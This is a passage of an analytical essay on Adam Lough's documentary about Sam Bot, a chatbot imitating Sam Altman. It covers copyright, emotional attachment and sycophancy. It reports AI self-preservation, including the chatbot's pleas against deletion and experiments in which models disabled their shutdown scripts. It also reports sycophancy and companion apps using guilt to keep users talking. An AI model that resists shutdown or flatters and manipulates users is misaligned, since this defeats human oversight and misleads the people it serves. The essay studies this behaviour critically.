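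Accounts differ on how far Sam Bot's direction went. Small (2026), in *Sam Altman Ignored His Interview Requests, So This Filmmaker Created a Deepfake*, writes that it "nearly took over directorial control" before lawyers stepped in and explained that AI-created works can't have copyright. According to Film Independent, Lough decided to let Sam Bot direct the rest of the film, and the lawyers concluded that this was less of a problem than it seemed, because people were making the film on the chatbot's instructions. Most of its directions couldn't be filmed. Perhaps the filmmakers shot what they could and used Runway for some of the rest, but none of the three accounts explains this.

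The difference matters legally because US copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system named as its author. The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, according to Bomboy's *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (2026). The Supreme Court's decision not to hear the case leaves the human-authorship rule in force, but the Court has not ruled on the rule, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) points out.

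Thaler's case was simple because he claimed no creative part in the picture. Jason Allen's is closer to a filmmaker's work. He made a picture with the image generator Midjourney and revised it in Photoshop, and it won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He argues that his extensive work with Midjourney makes him the author. The government replied in January 2026, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), that he had picked his favourite from the images the software produced, and that the machine-made image could not be copyrighted. The case was still before the court in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). The Copyright Office currently holds that prompts alone are not enough for copyright, but a person's own additions and creative arrangement of AI material can qualify.

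On that view, copyright protects whatever Lough's crew filmed on Sam Bot's instructions. It probably doesn't protect the clips that Runway generated, although it would protect Lough's editing of them into the film. Other people might be free to copy those clips, but not the rest of the documentary. This matters little for a joke in a comedy, but a studio that generated most of a feature this way could lose control of its main asset.

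The scene is weak evidence that humans direct better than AI. Lough expected failure, and the worse the result was, the better it suited his comedy. He gave the job to a chatbot built to imitate a technology executive, and nobody gave a human director the same task for comparison. The scene also mixes two kinds of failure. The ideas came from Sam Bot and the pictures from Runway, so a better video model might have produced better-looking footage of an equally bad scene. Unless Lough remade the scene after the festival, he used a version of Runway older than Gen-4, which the company released at the end of March 2025 and promoted for keeping characters consistent from shot to shot.

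The film also provided some evidence that AI can do some of a writer's work. Lough called the interview script that ChatGPT generated "surprisingly good", and writing scripts is the work he is most afraid of losing.

### "Quaint" now, "perfect" soon

In January 2026, Lough told Nolan that the film belongs to "a very quaint moment in AI history", when AI still hallucinated and created slop. "That's not what the future is going to be," he said. "AI will very quickly become perfect."

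This is technically consistent with what he said in March 2025, since a perfect tool is still a tool, AI could take many jobs without taking "all our jobs", and "anytime soon" is vague. But in March he presented his reassurance as the lesson of making the film, and much of what the film shows is AI doing things badly. If those failures were temporary, the lesson stops applying as AI improves. A ToddCast heading from later in January contains a stronger warning, that any job done on a computer could disappear within three years. That would include screenwriting and editing, but the speaker may have been Todd.

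In March 2025, Lough was hopeful about the film business for reasons that had little to do with AI. Sean Baker's *Anora*, an independent film made for $6 million, had just won five Oscars, and Lough told Doc Walks that he probably wouldn't have been so positive without it. He objected, though, when the hosts called his view "rosy".

Eleven months after his "perfect" remark, Lough seems to have been right about the direction of the technology and, for individual shots, about its speed. His Altman looked like a video game character, while the AI-generated Altman that Meta's Alexandr Wang posted in November 2026 looked realistic. Davis Wright Tremaine's *GenAI Creates Realistic Audiovisual Content* (2026) had already advised studios in March to specify in their contracts who controls AI versions of an actor's voice, likeness and performance. Studios had also begun to use generated footage openly.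 Netflix said in July 2025 that it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in the series *El Eternauta*, and that this was ten times faster than using conventional effects.

Longer works fared worse that year. The director Darren Aronofsky's studio made *On This Day... 1776*, a series about the American Revolution with AI-generated versions of George Washington and Benjamin Franklin. Critics quoted in *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* complained of "waxen characters" and repetitive camera movements. *Critterz*, one of the first features made mainly with AI, was due to premiere at the Cannes Film Festival until OpenAI shut down Sora, which the film's director, Nik Kleverov, had been relying on. He told Masters of Scale's *OpenAI's Critterz blowback* that people were "pre-boycotting our film before it even existed". He also said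 that filmmakers were adopting the tools anyway and would use them more. "Perfect" picture quality would not have prevented the boycott or the loss of Sora. *Critterz* still had human screenwriters, from the team behind *Paddington in Peru*.

The WGA says there are now fewer jobs for writers, but when explaining the strain on its health fund, it blames the contraction of the industry and does not mention AI. The iHeart episode suggests that AI is automating junior creative jobs first. Lough's prediction that AI would not take "all our jobs" could therefore be correct even if beginners struggled to get started, because established directors like him could keep working.

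## Living with Sam Bot and what it changed

Lough wanted Sam Bot for an interview and ended up living with it for months. The day before the premiere he told Doc Walks that it had become "like part of my family". That spring, anlen and Cizek asked what he had gained or lost by talking to Sam Bot instead of the real Altman. "It sounds cheesy, but honestly, I do feel like I gained a friend," he said, adding that he doubted he would have got that from Altman.

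By January 2026, Lough was comparing Sam Bot to his children. It had started out "just dumb and nonsensical", he told Pearlman, and seeing it improve reminded him of watching them develop, "in large part because of your effect on them". He also thought J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, might have felt a similar attachment to it after putting in so much work. The Oppenheimer comparison is an odd one for Lough to choose, because Jadoun, perhaps with others, built Sam Bot. Liedtke notes that people usually compare Altman to Oppenheimer.

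Sam Bot may have improved less than Lough thought. A language model doesn't normally learn from its conversations. Its input includes the conversation so far, so its replies can become more relevant as the user tells it more, and some chatbots also save notes for next time. Jadoun may have adjusted the software along the way, and Lough probably got better at asking it questions. If Sam Bot was mostly drawing on what Lough had already told it, then he was right that he caused the change, but a child's development is a poor analogy for it. Hyperreal Film Club's *SXSW '25* (2025) describes Sam Bot as a reflection of the answers Lough thought he wanted from Altman.

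Lough was hard on himself about this. "I think that's on me," he told Nolan, and he guessed that it showed he was "gullible" and "naive". He may have been too harsh, because people grew attached to much simpler chatbots. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Lough also knew how Sam Bot had come about and grew attached to it anyway. He called it "he", partly because of its male voice, he told Pearlman.

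### The hamster and the browser

In the film, Kara Swisher tries to talk Lough out of his attachment to Sam Bot. Lough told Pearlman that she called it an inanimate object, "just a stupid iPad" with some code on it that talked to him. He answers her with a scene about his son's hamster, which dies around the time he has to part with Sam Bot. The hamster "wasn't just a rodent to my son", he said, and "Sam Bot was kind of like my hamster."

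Swisher was talking about what Sam Bot is, and Lough about what it meant to him, so both could be right. The hamster comparison shows that a loss can hurt even when other people think it trivial. But a hamster can be hungry or frightened whether or not a child loves it, which is why its owner has duties to it. Nothing in Lough's reply suggests that Sam Bot could be harmed in that way. If only Lough's feelings were at stake, deleting Sam Bot would have saddened him without wronging the chatbot. He may not have meant to argue otherwise, since he also called the hamster a "metaphor" for his mixed feelings.

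The critic Matt Zoller Seitz thinks the film takes this attachment far too seriously. In *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review*, he writes that it presents the possible deletion of Sam Bot as a dilemma as wrenching as the end of *Old Yeller*, when it is closer to deleting a spare copy of a web browser. He also doubts that an experienced director could have failed to foresee the legal problem that causes the crisis. He thinks Lough's young son has a healthier attitude, because the boy treats Sam Bot as a slightly defective toy that gets caught pretending to know more than it does.

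In *Film Review*, for The Arts Fuse, Preston Gralla argues that if someone as sharp as Lough has trouble deciding whether Sam Bot is sentient, the technology is more insidious than people imagined. He adds that a Sam Bot built with newer tools would be even more convincing. His argument assumes Lough's struggle was sincere, but Lough told Pearlman that he had been aware of the manipulation.

Seitz is right about the deletion but too quick to say that people's attachments to "fake beings" belong in some other film. Lough became fond of a chatbot that he knew was an imitation and that was often wrong. His fondness is interesting even if little depended on whether he kept the bot. Ben Kenigsberg of the New York Times, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, found the film "annoying and self-amused" but credited it with showing the dangers of investing emotionally in AI.

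### Was Sam Bot manipulating him?

Lough told Pearlman that he thought it was, because Jadoun had instructed Sam Bot to be friendly, AI in general tells people what they want to hear, and the bot "wanted to stay alive". These claims are very different, and some have better evidence than others.

The claim that the chatbot was instructed to be friendly is the easiest to believe. Lough is the only source for this, but chatbot builders routinely add such instructions. "Manipulation" seems a strong word, given that Lough commissioned the chatbot and knew about the instruction.

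Of the three, flattery is the best documented in chatbots generally. Researchers call it sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. Lough's example was ChatGPT, which he said Altman "had to change" a couple of months earlier because it was too sycophantic. He was probably thinking of an update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later, almost nine months before the interview appeared. Users had posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas.

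OpenAI's explanation also partly answers a question Lough left open. He told Pearlman that AI manipulates people because it "wants to make humans happy", but that he didn't know the motivation behind that. Developers adjust a model by giving it a numerical reward for good replies, so that it produces more of them. For this update, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company said this weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. People often give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, so a model trained on those ratings will tend to agree more, without having any motive of its own.

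Sycophancy continued after the withdrawal. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives, a flattering chatbot left people surer that they were in the right and less willing to reconcile. Participants also rated its replies higher and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem completely.

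For an honest opinion about an argument with a friend, Lough suggested asking the chatbot about "two guys" who got into an argument instead of saying "I". This makes sense because the chatbot then has no obvious side to take, although a user can still reveal their side by giving a slanted account.

The evidence that Sam Bot itself was flattering comes from what viewers saw. Film Obsessive's *SXSW 2025* (2025) calls it "very good at parroting back the things that Adam wants to hear", and Liedtke also mentions flattery. This is to be expected from a chatbot built on an ordinary language model with an added instruction to be friendly.

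### Pleading for its life

Lough's weakest claim is that Sam Bot pleaded for its life because it wanted to live. According to Liedtke, it told Lough "I am not just a tool" and said it was asking for its life "for the sake of the greater good". It also asked whether Lough's lawyers would "defend my right to exist". Lough thinks these pleas began after it knew he was considering destroying it.

A language model can write such pleas without wanting anything, because its training text includes decades of science fiction in which machines beg people not to switch them off. When a user seems upset and tells a chatbot that he may have to delete it, a plea is a likely reply. Sam Bot's pleas also suit its role, since an imitation of Altman would naturally talk about AI's potential "to improve human lives".

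Lough could have tested his explanation by repeating the conversation with small changes. If he had told Sam Bot that deletion was a noble end to a successful experiment, it might well have agreed and thanked him. If its plea depended on the user's tone, it would be poor evidence of a lasting desire to survive. There is no sign that the filmmakers tried this, and they had little reason to, because a chatbot calmly accepting its deletion would have made a duller ending. Lough told anlen and Cizek that there was "way more" of his time with Sam Bot than the film includes, so viewers see only the exchanges he chose.

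Better evidence on self-preservation comes from experiments in which models could prevent their own shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models simple maths problems and control of a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so that they could carry on. OpenAI's o3 did this in 7 of 100 early runs despite being told to allow the shutdown, and far more often without that instruction.

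Although this looks like a survival instinct, the models had also been told to finish the problems and may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) and found that the resistance disappeared when they told the models clearly that the shutdown took priority. Palisade then reported that some models still interfered under clearer instructions, and did so more when the prompt said they would never run again. The cause is unsettled, but the behaviour is worrying either way, because a model that disables its off switch is equally hard to stop whether it is trying to survive or to finish a task.

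None of this shows that Sam Bot had such a drive. As far as anyone has described it, Sam Bot could only talk, and the Palisade experiments used newer models trained to carry out tasks. But even if Lough was wrong about what it wanted, he could still be right that its words affected him. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In roughly four out of ten, the app responded with a tactic such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss out. In controlled tests, replies like these kept people chatting for longer after they had said goodbye. Sam Bot's pleas would have had a similar effect on a man who already thought of it as a friend.

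### The handover

The lawyers in the film told Lough it would be safest to delete Sam Bot and the material used to make it. His producers were worried too. He instead sent the bot to Altman through Swisher, "somewhat unwillingly" in Nolan's words. Pearlman thought the farewell was "pretty much a break-up" in which both seemed sad, and Lough said his own reaction had surprised him.

Lough told Liedtke he doesn't know what became of Sam Bot, and it isn't clear what he handed over. If the tablet only connected to a model on a company's servers, Altman received a tablet and perhaps a login, and Jadoun could still have had everything needed to make another Sam Bot. The handover also didn't remove the main legal risk, because the film still shows the imitation to paying audiences. But it did give Lough an ending in which he obeyed his producers without having to "kill" his friend and, if Swisher's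 delivery reached Altman, finally got a message to him.

### Did the film change his mind?

Lough's general statements about AI, put in order, move around less than his feelings about Sam Bot might suggest.

In March 2025 he told Doc Walks that parts of AI were "for sure scary". He compared it to a "very, very smart toddler that we're raising", which people would have to bring up carefully, and he thought "we're going to be okay". The comparison may have come from his months with Sam Bot. It casts "we" as the parents, though in practice a handful of companies do most of the work of developing AI.

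In December 2025, Lough told WIRED that he had become somewhat more positive about AI but was not a strong advocate of it. He approved of AI companionship for people who have no choice about being lonely, but not of using AI to replace human beings.

In January 2026 Lough sounded more suspicious. He told Pearlman that AI "really is manipulating us", to please people and for other reasons he didn't know. He mentioned that some people think it does this so it can eventually destroy humanity, and that others think it is broken and makes mistakes, but he didn't fully accept either view.

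In March 2026, with his film on the subject in cinemas, he told Liedtke that there was "a lot of anxiety around AI" and that the best way to get rid of it was to talk about it and "confront it head-on". This is reasonable advice, but it isn't a prediction. Talking might calm people whose fears are exaggerated, but people with good reason to worry about their jobs would need more than that.

Making the film seems to have changed him a little. He went into it worried about his job, his children and talk of human extinction, and came out calmer and somewhat warmer towards AI. The evidence is mostly his own recollection, since all the interviews took place after he made the film. His harsher tone in January can't have come from the filming alone, because he had finished the film before the hopeful interview in March 2025. Events between the two interviews are a more likely cause. OpenAI withdrew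 the sycophantic update that April, and Pearlman's introduction mentions a man who killed his mother after ChatGPT allegedly convinced him that she was spying on him and trying to poison him. Pearlman also asked him directly about manipulation and lying, while Doc Walks had asked what audiences should take away.

Lough mostly learned about himself from Sam Bot. He found that he could become attached to a chatbot while knowing that it was flattering him. That discovery is consistent with either optimism or pessimism about AI.

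### Company for the lonely

The distinction Lough drew for WIRED between relieving loneliness and replacing people is attractive, and research supports the idea that AI can relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion made people feel less lonely, about as much as talking to another person did and more than watching YouTube videos. Feeling heard seemed to account for much of the benefit. For someone housebound or recently widowed, that could matter a lot. But the paper's longest study lasted a week, which is too short to show whether people start to neglect their friends.

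A longer experiment is less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks, some by text and some by voice. Those who used it most each day tended to end up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Voice at first seemed to have an advantage over text, but this faded with heavy use. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so lonely people may have chatted more. Even so, the people Lough most wants AI to help could be the ones most likely to overuse it.

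His distinction also depends on knowing who has "no choice" about being lonely. A man who can't leave his house clearly qualifies, but a shy teenager is a harder case. A chatbot might help the teenager through a bad month, or make it easier to avoid the awkwardness of making friends. It can do both for the same person at different times, and a company that earns more when people keep talking has little reason to tell them when it has stopped helping.

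In March 2026, TechStuff asked Lough whether chatbots are the future of friendship. His own case fits neither side of the distinction he draws. He had company, with a family at home and a crew around him, and he didn't replace any of them with Sam Bot. But Seitz describes scenes of strain between Lough and his son during the production, and Hyperreal Film Club notes that Lough left his real child to work on a film in which he was raising an artificial one.
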